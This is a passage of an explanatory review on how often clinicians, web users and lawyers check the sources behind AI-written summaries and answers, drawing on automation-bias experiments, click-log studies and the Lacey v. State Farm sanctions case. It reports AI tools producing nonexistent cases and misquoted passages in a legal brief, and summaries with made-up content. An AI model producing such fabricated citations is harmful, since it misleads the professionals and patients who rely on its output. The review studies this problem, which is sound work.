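When the software failed to warn about a dangerous medicine, students were only a third as likely to look it up as when they had no software. They still used the reference, but the alert directed them to the wrong medicine. In the same scenarios, the software gave a false alert about a safe medicine, and students looked that medicine up 48.9% of the time.

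Convenience may explain part of this difference, since the alert gave direct access to the reference page for the medicine it named. Without an alert, students had to open the page from the medication chart or the order screen. A source-linked summary makes every link equally easy to reach, which might help. But a wrong statement that reads normally is like a missing alert, because nothing prompts the reader to check that line in particular.

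Students also differed a great deal in how much they checked. Of the 120 students, 34 opened at least one reference in all six scenarios, and 11 never opened any. All were told to double check, so a hospital policy that tells clinicians to verify summaries probably won't produce uniform checking either.

The percentages would not carry over to a hospital. Every scenario contained a dangerous order, while a good summary tool makes serious mistakes far less often, and students know less about drugs than experienced doctors do. In addition, the drug reference contained general information, whereas a source link leads to the patient's own notes. The comparison between the conditions is more reliable, because the same students completed all of them in random order.

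### Missed errors after opening the source

Some students missed an error even after opening the reference that would have revealed it. This was true of 40 of the 113 missed errors (35%) in the scenarios without alerts and 17 of 185 (9%) in those with incorrect alerts. Students who wrongly withheld a safe medicine had opened its reference in 51 of 147 cases (35%).

Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran two experiments on how an automated aid affects its users. According to Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, Manzey and colleagues attribute the effect to automation bias, in which people who trust the aid put less mental effort into the information they open. The prescribing logs are consistent with that idea, although the differences are modest. Students who caught the planted error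 spent 28.4% of their task time reading references, compared with 24.7% for those who missed it.

A person can also see the evidence and decide that it doesn't matter. Some students overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine, giving reasons such as "patient usual dose". A doctor could likewise open a source link, notice that the note disagrees with the summary and assume that the note is out of date.

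Catching an error also doesn't show that a student opened the reference. With incorrect alerts, students caught the planted error 55 times, 35 of them without opening the reference. They may have known that the medicine was dangerous, or left it out for some other reason. Because clicking is not the same as checking, error counts and click logs can't replace each other.

Opening the source did seem to help. When alerts were incorrect, students missed 45.9% of errors if they had opened the relevant reference and 82.8% if they had not. Students chose what to open, so some of this gap may have arisen because careful students both looked up more medicines and knew more about them. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera still think reduced checking very likely caused some of the errors.

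### More work, shorter reading

The researchers varied the workload by giving students either three or eight medicines to prescribe. The longer scenarios also had nine further details, such as symptoms and test results, instead of three. Students found the longer scenarios significantly more demanding.

| Measure | Three medicines | Eight medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 51.7% | 42.5% |
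| Opened it, correct alert | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Opened it, incorrect alert | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Missed the error, no alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the error, incorrect alert | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Share of task time spent reading references | 33.6% | 19.5% |

The heavier workload had no significant effect on how often students opened the crucial reference or missed the error, but it reduced the share of their time they spent reading references.

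Students spent a smaller share of their time reading when they had eight prescriptions to enter than when they had three, but not necessarily less time in total, because the scenarios took longer. The median time for a scenario was 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight. Multiplying these medians by the shares in the table gives about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These estimates are rough because the medians cover all scenarios, while the shares cover only those in which the student opened a reference. But they suggest that students spent about the same total time reading whether they had three medicines or eight.

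If doctors on a busy ward opened as many source links as usual but read each passage for half as long, a hospital that counted only clicks would miss the change. The time a cited passage stays on the screen would be a better indicator of the effect of workload.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out an effect of workload on errors. They suspect that the two versions of the task were too similar in difficulty, because students without alerts missed nearly half of the errors even in the short scenarios. They also set no time limit, so students whose scenarios had eight medicines could take longer, which a doctor with a full clinic can't do.

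In a separate analysis of the experiment, students who missed errors had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them, meaning they put less mental effort into the task. Overload therefore apparently did not cause the missed errors. Many of these students seem to have relied on the software to save effort, even when they had time to check.

Interruptions made no significant difference to errors either. In three of the nine scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were reading drug information and had them calculate a dose. When the alerts were incorrect, students missed 79.3% of the planted errors in the interrupted scenarios and 79.2% in the comparable uninterrupted ones. Their half-finished orders were still on the screen when they returned, which probably helped them resume. Doctors interrupted while reading a summary may not have this help, because they may come back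 to a different patient's chart.

### Reminders in busy clinics

Records from working clinics cover real workloads, but they usually measure how clinicians respond to alerts, not whether they check information. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the record system showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts.

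Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, after adjustment for other factors. A five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (shown again to the same clinician for the same patient in the same year) was associated with a 10% lower rate.

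A 30% drop in acceptance for each additional reminder per visit is large enough to cancel out the extra reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. One who received 4.2 would see 31% more reminders but be only 70% as likely to accept each, and so would accept about 92% as many in total (1.31 × 0.70). If source links worked the same way, clinicians could open fewer links after a developer added more to a summary. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so the reminders may not have caused the difference. The pattern was also not entirely consistent with overload, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

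The number of visits in a year is also a poor measure of pressure. A part-time doctor can have a modest annual total and still regularly run an hour behind. Ancker and colleagues had no information on time pressure or interruptions, which they say probably made effects harder to detect. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that doctors check less on their busiest days.

Accepting a reminder also differs from checking it. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. A clinician who dismissed a flu vaccine reminder may have read it carefully and learned from the patient that a pharmacy had already given the vaccine.

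The results on repeated reminders may be the most relevant part of the study for chart summaries. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of a reminder's later repeats for the same patient if they had dismissed it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. Software that writes a new summary before each visit will also repeat itself, because most of a patient's history doesn't change. A doctor who has once confirmed the date of an operation has little reason to confirm it again. But the model may word the same fact differently next time and get it wrong, and the doctor may treat the new sentence as one they have already checked.

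The timing of information could matter too. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), participants typically said they quickly dismissed alerts triggered by opening a patient's chart. One explained that they opened a chart "with a very specific goal" and that the alert was about something else. Some AI summaries also appear when the chart opens, so doctors may skip them for the same reason.

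### Practice with the tool

Evidence is mixed on whether people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. The drop probably occurred because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which the response to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

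Getting used to AI summaries differs from getting used to reminders, because each summary is new text and the reader gradually forms an impression of how accurate the summaries are. Experiments in process control come closer to this situation. In a typical experiment, an operator supervises a simulated system with the help of software that raises alarms and diagnoses faults. The operator can look at the underlying readings before accepting a diagnosis, much as a doctor can open the source note. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who looked at less of this information were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, and others in which some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after looking at all the information they needed.

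Letting people see the software fail might make them check more. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a complex simulation with several tasks at once. During training, some participants saw the software fail to report faults, while the others learned only that failures might occur.

Participants who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no less complacent about the software's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors as the others. They had apparently learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had experienced. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on how they treated the diagnoses.

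If clinicians learn in the same way, a doctor who once found a diagnosis missing from a summary might look for omissions in later summaries but still accept the doses they list. A training session would then need to include an example of each common type of error, such as a wrong dose, a wrong date and an outdated drug. However, one physician in Verma and colleagues' sessions became wary of the summaries in general after finding a badly wrong one, so a bad enough failure may have a broader effect.

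Warnings alone seem to have little effect. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and had just watched a video on how to use the drug reference, yet they looked up only 15.4% of the dangerous medicines that the software failed to flag. The researchers conclude that attempts to reduce automation bias, including prompts to verify, have had little success so far.

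This problem may become harder to solve as tools become more accurate. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias, leaving people less able to catch the remaining failures. In their own experiment, students encountered false alerts in three of nine scenarios. But a doctor may read dozens of correct summaries before coming across a serious mistake, and by then may no longer be looking for one.

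Greater accuracy can still reduce harm even if it leads doctors to check less. In an invented example, a tool makes a serious error in 4% of its summaries and doctors miss 60% of those errors, so 2.4% of summaries mislead someone. A better version makes errors in 2%, and doctors miss 80% of them because they trust it more, so 1.6% of summaries mislead someone. The gain would disappear only if the share of errors missed rose enough to offset the drop in errors. The example assumes that errors are equally harmful in both versions.

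Expertise offers some protection, but probably not against complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts. Experts can't apply their knowledge if they don't check, though they may find checking easier than novices do. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), a randomized trial, cites earlier work in which experts experienced less cognitive load than novices from the same amount of information.

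The pharmacist trial is also relevant to how much evidence a tool should display. The researchers compared simple AI help with a version that added a histogram of the AI's uncertainty. They favour the simple version for routine medication checks and argue that extra information about advice can make people less vigilant by giving them more to process. A source link avoids some of this by hiding the evidence until the reader opens it, but the reader has to decide to do so.

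### Planted errors in AI advice

More recent trials have used language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes one in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

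The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, and without an untrained group in the trial, we can't tell whether it helped at all. The trial also provides little evidence about source links, because the cases were short and fictitious, and physicians had to recognize mistakes from the case description and their own medical knowledge. Even an excellent diagnostician reading a chart summary may have no way to tell that a dose is wrong without opening the record.

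*For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts notes from conversations, reports that having a person check notes made by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, since the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. In simulations of AI-drafted notes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

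In the NYU study *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), ten residents between them edited two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by the patient's own physicians and one by a language model. They had three minutes per draft. The AI drafts averaged 282 words, so a resident had less than two-thirds of a second per word to read the draft, compare it with what they remembered of the record and fix it.

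On average, residents changed 31.5% of the text in AI drafts and 44.8% in physicians' drafts. Eight hospital physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, with two rating each pair. They judged which version had less made-up content but did not count the remaining errors.

| Judgement on made-up content | Number of ratings (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Physician version slightly better | 43 |
| Physician version significantly better | 9 |
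| No difference | 129 |
| AI version better | 19 |

The AI versions scored slightly worse, by about one point on average on a scale from −10 to 10. The evaluators attributed much of the difference to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, but they rated the AI versions as clearly more complete. Two evaluators often rated the same pair differently, though their answers were usually within one step on a five-step scale.

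The study was not designed to test whether residents trusted the AI too much. The residents did not know which drafts came from the AI. Some may have guessed from the style, but the others could hardly have deferred to a draft because a machine wrote it. Fluent writing may have hidden mistakes in the AI drafts, or these drafts may have started with more of them.

The evaluators saw only the edited versions, so the share of errors that residents caught is unknown. If an AI draft starts with ten made-up statements and the resident removes eight, while a physician's draft starts with one and the resident removes none, the AI version still ends up with twice as many, even though the resident caught 80% of its errors. To measure how well residents check drafts, the researchers would have needed to count the errors in each draft before editing as well as after.

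The study also did not measure the effect of time pressure, because every resident had the same three-minute limit. The researchers chose that limit to imitate clinical work, which makes the result more realistic.

NYU has since added citations that link facts in the AI drafts to clinical notes. A good test would be to repeat the study with the new version, giving only some residents the links and having the software log each click. This could show whether the links reduce made-up content and whether three minutes leaves residents any time to use them.

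### Time pressure and familiarity with the patient

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied either time pressure or familiarity with the patient while clinicians reviewed source-linked text. Recent trials have varied other factors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomized 72 physicians to test whether a behavioural nudge would make them more critical of ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. In Duke's trial of Scout, Gao and colleagues measured how demanding participants found the work but did not vary their workload or deadlines.

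The argument that doctors open fewer source links when they are busy is therefore based on analogy. The prescribing experiment is the closest match because it recorded actual openings, but the heavier workload mainly reduced the time students spent reading, and they had no deadline. The research on complacency gives a better reason to expect less checking when people divide their attention among several tasks, though much of it comes from settings very unlike a hospital. It would be reasonable to plan for less checking on busy days, but not to estimate how much less.

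Familiarity with the patient has even less experimental support. The prescribing experiment and the ChatGPT trials used invented patients, so no participant could have known them. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera recruited students to limit differences in knowledge and experience, and they advise doctors to take extra care with unfamiliar medicines and unfamiliar problems. Extending that advice to unfamiliar patients is sensible, but their experiment did not test it. Knowing the patient could reduce missed errors by making them easier to notice, or increase them by making checking seem less necessary.

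Researchers could study time pressure and familiarity with the patient in one experiment. Each doctor would read a randomly chosen half of the charts a week in advance, so that familiarity would not depend on which patients the doctor already knew. The doctor would then review summaries of all the charts, some under a strict time limit and some without one. The researchers would plant a few errors in the summaries and log every link the doctor opened. Suppose doctors open the links for 50% of wrong statements in one condition and 35% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 wrong statements in each condition. They would need more in practice, because statements reviewed by the same doctor are not independent.

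## How often people open cited sources in search and chatbots

Web researchers have the click logs that the published hospital studies lack. A search page with an AI-written answer at the top resembles a source-linked chart summary, since the reader can accept the text or open the links. The logs show how often people open optional links when nobody has told them to check. Few of these people were looking after a patient, so their rates can't predict how often clinicians on a ward will open links.

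### Google's AI summaries

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short machine-written answers with links, at the top of many results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Visits to pages with an AI summary | Visits to pages without one |
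|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's 1% is the click rate per summary shown. Pew counted only the first three cited links in each summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. It also looked only at the next page each person visited, so each visit could count for at most one click. The click rate per counted link was therefore about a third of 1%.

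Pew's method could have made the figure too low or too high. The researchers didn't have the original results pages, so they ran the searches again in April. They may have missed clicks on cited links that had disappeared by then, and they didn't count clicks on a fourth or fifth source. But if a link appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, they counted a click on it as a click in the summary.

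A later conference paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the type of search explained the drop in clicks on ordinary results. Long searches and questions produce summaries more often, and people might click less after such searches even without a summary. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between people. They don't claim that the summaries caused the drop, because the study didn't randomly assign which searches had one.

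The data cover 91,121 visits to results pages. If about 18% of those visits had a summary, the 1% click rate represents only about 160 clicks, so it is rough.

Google disputed the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative of its traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). These objections are a reason not to rely on the exact percentage, but the opening rate would still be low if it were several times higher.

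### Cited articles at The Washington Post

Newspaper readers opened cited sources much more often. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran in October and early November 2024 with 37,561 people who searched its site. The newspaper randomly assigned 10,922 of them to see an AI answer, citing up to five of its articles, above the ordinary results. The rest saw only the ordinary results.

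After about 14% of searches with AI answers, the reader's next action was to open a cited article. Lee and colleagues report this as a rise of 14 percentage points, but the comparison group had no AI answers and so no cited articles to open. If every answer cited five articles, the rate per link was just under 3%.

Some of these readers may not have clicked the citation itself. The researchers counted any article a reader opened after an AI answer had cited it in the same session, so the reader could apparently have opened it from the ordinary results further down the page.

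With AI answers, the share of searches followed by a click on a result other than the cited articles was 21 points lower. Clicks on the cited articles offset about two-thirds of that drop, so the share of searches that led straight to an article was roughly 7 points lower. Readers more often searched again instead. Something similar may have happened at NYU Langone, where some clinicians said they skipped full notes.

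Readers opened sources much more often at the Post than on Google, presumably because they had come to the newspaper's site to read articles and the cited articles were on the same site. Source links in a chart summary also lead to documents in the same system, so in that respect the Post is the better comparison. But as Lee and colleagues point out, readers may click to verify an answer, to get more detail or to fill a gap, and the log doesn't show which.

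### ChatGPT sessions

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses US households' desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. People visited an outside website from ChatGPT in 5.4% of 409,133 sessions, and from Google in 31.1% of queries.

These two percentages have different denominators. A Google query is one search, while a ChatGPT session is a conversation that may contain many questions and answers. ChatGPT answered many requests without searching the web, so some sessions may have offered no links. The rate among sessions with links is presumably higher than 5.4%, but the records don't identify those sessions.

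How often people visited an outside site varied with what else they were doing online. Shi and colleagues couldn't see the questions, so they classified each session by the other sites the household visited in the 15 minutes before and after it. People visited an outside site in 13.6% of sessions near visits to programming and technical sites, 12.9% of those near visits to academic research sites, and 9.5% of those near visits to brands' online shops, where many of the clicks were probably about buying something. The rate was among the lowest near visits to reference sites, even though people there were presumably looking up facts.

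Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it during the ten months, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google. Most of the 74.4% could be due to light use, since households averaged only about seven ChatGPT sessions each, against more than 200 Google queries. If every household had exactly seven sessions and a 5.4% chance of clicking in each, about 68% would have had no clicks (0.946⁷ ≈ 0.68). A hospital that reports a rate per user soon after launch would have the same problem.

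### References on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an older and much larger test case. Its editors must cite reliable sources so that readers can check the content, much as hospitals rely on clinicians to check a summary. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in March and April 2019.

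Wikipedia readers clicked a reference link in 0.29% of page views, or about one in 345. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Desktop readers also held the mouse over a footnote number for more than a second, which displays the reference, in 1.4% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses cited in the articles, 93% received no clicks in four weeks.

The choice of denominator can change how often readers appear to open sources. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, notes that the site's 35 million reference links received more than 14 million clicks in a month. That is about 0.4 clicks per link, but it is not an opening rate of 40%. An opening rate has to count every time a link was available to a reader, which may be thousands of times a month for a link on a popular page.

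Readers clicked references more often in short and low-quality articles. When Piccardi and colleagues matched articles on topic, popularity and number of references, the click rate was 0.68% for short articles and 0.27% for long ones. Readers also clicked less in individual articles after they had grown considerably longer between October 2018 and April 2019. The researchers conclude that people turn to the references when the article doesn't tell them what they want to know.

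This motive differs from checking. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' sessions seem to have had a similar one, leaving the summary mostly when it lacked something. If clinicians behave like Wikipedia's readers, they would click fewer links in a fuller summary, even though it would contain more statements that could be wrong.

Readers were also more likely to click references for statements about births, deaths, marriages, relationships and recent events, and less likely to click those for statements about awards and career moves. In science and technology articles, they favoured sources that were free to read. However, these patterns predicted individual clicks only slightly better than chance.

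*Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared Wikipedia's medical articles, which are closer to the clinical setting, with the rest of the site over almost the same period. Its click count includes all links to outside websites, so it is higher than a count of reference clicks alone would be.

| Measure | Medical articles | Other articles |
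|---|---|---|
| Page views for each hover over a link | 120.5 | 203.5 |
| Page views for each click on an outside link | 227.6 | 146.7 |
| Average number of outside links per article | 29.0 | 11.7 |
| Estimated links shown for each click | 6,600 | 1,700 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. It is approximate because popular articles tend to be longer and have more links than average. Readers of medical articles clicked about a third less often per page view but about three-quarters less often per link.

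They also hovered over links more often than other readers. Maggio and colleagues suggest that people with medical training can judge a source from its title, journal and date, without opening it. This is plausible, but the logs didn't identify the readers' professions. A clinician might judge a chart citation the same way, trusting a cardiology consultation from last Tuesday more than an old note from another department. That would help the clinician check whether the source is suitable, but not whether the summary quotes it correctly.

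### Sources and reliance on wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether source links change what people believe, which logs don't show. They had 308 US adults each answer eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer included an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources, most of which were accurate and relevant.

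| Theta's answer | Agreed with it, no sources | Agreed with it, sources shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The researchers decided at random which answers had sources, so this is good evidence that the sources caused the difference. Even so, participants accepted most of the wrong answers.

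Kim and colleagues also found that participants opened at least one source for 318 of the 1,232 answers that included sources (25.8%). The researchers recorded only whether a participant had clicked, not how many of the three links they opened, so the rate per link could be anywhere from 8.6% to 25.8%.

Clicking varied widely between participants. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in each of their four answers with sources. Those 45 people, about 15% of the total, accounted for 57% of the answers where a source was opened. MedKnowts had a similar pattern on a very small scale, where one scribe made nearly all the clicks.

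Participants opened sources for 164 of 616 right answers and 154 of 616 wrong ones. The ratio *k*, the rate at which people open links for wrong statements divided by the rate for right ones, was about 0.94, so participants did no better than if they had picked answers to check at random. Doctors say they open OpenEvidence's citations when a result surprises them, but Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so a wrong answer would seldom have looked surprising.

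When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway. Most of those who opened a source still answered incorrectly, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment likewise missed some errors after opening the right drug reference.

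The same researchers had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants checked sources in 63.8% of the tasks that had them, about two and a half times the rate in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues warn that thinking aloud can change how people behave. ChatGPT also often gave sources only when participants asked for them, and someone who has asked for a source is likely to look at it. Both are reasons to expect less checking in routine care than in the observed sessions with chart summaries.

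### Citations and trust

A link can also make people more confident even if they don't open it. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Their accuracy also rose, but only from 21.8% to 31.8%.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask an AI chatbot ten questions each on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people received citations that matched the answer, while others received random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

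Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did.

The experiment also linked checking to lower trust, but participants chose for themselves whether to check. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, as the researchers' theory predicts. Others may have lost trust because they found an irrelevant source. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to tell a random half of the participants to check.

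The software in this experiment recorded a check when a participant held the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address but did not open the source. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of 197 people did it at least once (42.1%). When people checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations therefore seem to have raised ratings mainly when people did not check them, although this comparison is not randomized either.

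If a hospital adds links that few clinicians open, the main risk is that the links may make a summary seem better supported, even though clinicians who never open them can't tell a sound citation from a bad one. Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but their sources were mostly accurate and their participants had few competing tasks.

People don't seem much more likely to check sources when the question is about health. Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), in *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?*, tested several screen layouts for a system that answers medical questions. With every layout, only a small number of participants followed the links to verify an answer. Those who did made better health decisions, but this may be because more careful people both check more and decide better.

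The layout result conflicts somewhat with the Vanderbilt finding on screen design, perhaps because the Vanderbilt links offered new information rather than support for an answer already on the screen. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, observe that there are many ways to help users verify AI answers but little evidence on how people use them when making decisions.

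### Rates on a common footing

The published percentages range from 0.29% to 25.8%, but they count different actions and have different denominators.

| Evidence | What counted | Denominator | Rate | Approximate rate per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Click on a reference link | Page views | 0.29% | Well below 0.1% |
| Pew Research Center | Next page was one of the first three cited links | Visits to pages with an AI summary | 1% | 0.3% |
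| Shi and colleagues | Visit to any outside site from ChatGPT | Sessions, with or without links | 5.4% | Unknown |
| Ding and colleagues | Mouse held over a citation | Answers with citations | 9.8% | Unknown |
| Lee and colleagues | Next action was to open a cited article | Searches with an AI answer | About 14% | About 3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Click on at least one of three sources | Answers with sources | 25.8% | 8.6% to 25.8% |

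The rate per link for Wikipedia assumes that the pages people viewed had at least a handful of links, and the rate for the Post assumes five citations per answer. The figures from Pew, Lee and Kim are the closest equivalents to a rate per summary, because all three count answers that came with sources. Even so, the highest is about 26 times the lowest. The highest comes from a paid experiment in which participants had to settle on an answer, and the lowest comes from ordinary searching, in which many people probably wanted something trivial.

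The share of users who open at least one source is higher still. In Kim and colleagues' experiment it was 38.6%, though each participant had only four answers with sources.

### From web readers to clinicians

Clinicians have stronger reasons than most web users to open a source. They are responsible for what they do with the information, and a mistake could harm a patient. The source is also part of the record they are already using, so they don't have to visit an unfamiliar website that may require a subscription. The higher rate at the Post suggests that this convenience may help.

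Even with three links directly below the answer, participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened none of them about three-quarters of the time. None of the web studies tested whether legal responsibility makes people check more, so its effect is unknown. In the prescribing experiment, some students opened no references despite clear instructions to double-check.

Lack of time would make clinicians open sources less often. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source may have spent some of the extra minute thinking rather than reading. Clinicians at NYU Langone spent only about three minutes per visit on chart review, so a one-minute check would take up a third of that time. Checking a link to a highlighted sentence should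 take much less time, but a summary may contain dozens of statements to check.

Doctors who know the patient could click less, but knowing the patient could also raise *k* well above 1, because a wrong statement is more likely to look wrong to them. Doctors who have never met the patient are more like Kim and colleagues' participants, who had little basis for judging which answers needed checking.

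The comparison is also complicated by why people click. Some web clicks are for shopping, entertainment or further reading, so the web rates overstate how often people check sources. But many searches, such as those for a shop's opening hours, give answers that aren't worth checking, which lowers the rates. Clinicians may also open a cited note to read the rest of it, and a hospital could not tell from its click log whether they were checking the summary.

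Clinicians probably open a source in more than 1% of AI chart summaries, because they have more at stake than someone searching Google and the source is easier to reach. The web studies don't support a better estimate, but they give reason to doubt that clinicians open most of the links. If each summary had ten links, a clinician who opened one in every summary would still leave 90% of them unopened.

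## Whether lawyers check the citations AI tools give them

Lawyers are the closest professional comparison with clinicians who read AI chart summaries. Some lawyers file citations that nobody has checked, even though courts can fine or suspend them for false citations and they know that an opponent or a judge may look up the cases. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments.

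### Lacey v. State Farm

Court records rarely show how a false citation got past everyone who worked on a document. The record in Lacey v. State Farm (C.D. Cal. 2025) does, because three lawyers had to account for their work under oath. Their statements are attached to the federal court's sanctions order.

Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle part of the case. On April 7, 2025, he asked both sides for a short brief on whether he should privately inspect documents that State Farm had withheld. The briefs were due at noon on April 14.

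Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Lacey. A senior partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial due to start on April 14, so he sent colleagues an outline instead of a fuller draft. He had used Google's Gemini and two products sold to lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool. He did not tell the lawyers at K&L Gates this, and they did not ask.

| Date in April 2025 | Who could have checked | What they did |
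|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Senior partner, Ellis George | Sent the outline without checking its citations |
| 9–13 | Associate, K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked the cases they had found themselves, but not those from the outline |
| 12 | Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft without checking citations |
| 13–14 | Ellis George | Finalized and filed the brief without a thorough citation check |
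| 14, late afternoon | Both firms | Replaced two citations that Wilner had questioned and left the rest |
| 15–18 | All three lawyers | Checked every citation after Wilner demanded an explanation |

Each lawyer thought someone else had checked the citations or would check them. The associate, who had once worked at Ellis George, assumed the outline's sources were sound. The K&L Gates partner expected whoever finalized the brief to check the citations, and the senior partner expected the people drafting it to do so.

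Wilner found the errors because the brief interested him. He looked up several of the cases it cited but could not find one case, or a long quotation attributed to another. Two hours after he emailed the lawyers, they filed a new version that fixed those two problems but left about half a dozen others. Similarly, the medical students in the prescribing experiment looked up the medicine that an alert named and overlooked the dangerous one.

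The lawyers checked everything within three days once they had to. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. The senior partner's sworn list has ten corrections, some of which may be unrelated to AI.

| Fault | Number | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Case that appears not to exist | 2 | Look up the citation |
| Real case, but the quoted words are wrong or absent | 4 | Open the case and look for the words |
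| Real case, with quotation marks around a paraphrase | 2 | Open the case and compare the wording |
| Real case, with a wrong or missing page number | 2 | Open the case at the cited page |

Looking up each citation to see whether the case existed would have exposed only two of the ten faults.

Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out their briefs, denied their request for access to documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize individual lawyers, because he accepted their apologies as sincere.

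K&L Gates had a strict policy that blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training. The policy didn't help, because the citations arrived in an email from a trusted colleague. Nobody established which tool had produced the errors, and the senior partner thought he might have copied some of the research incorrectly.

### What Charlotin's database can show

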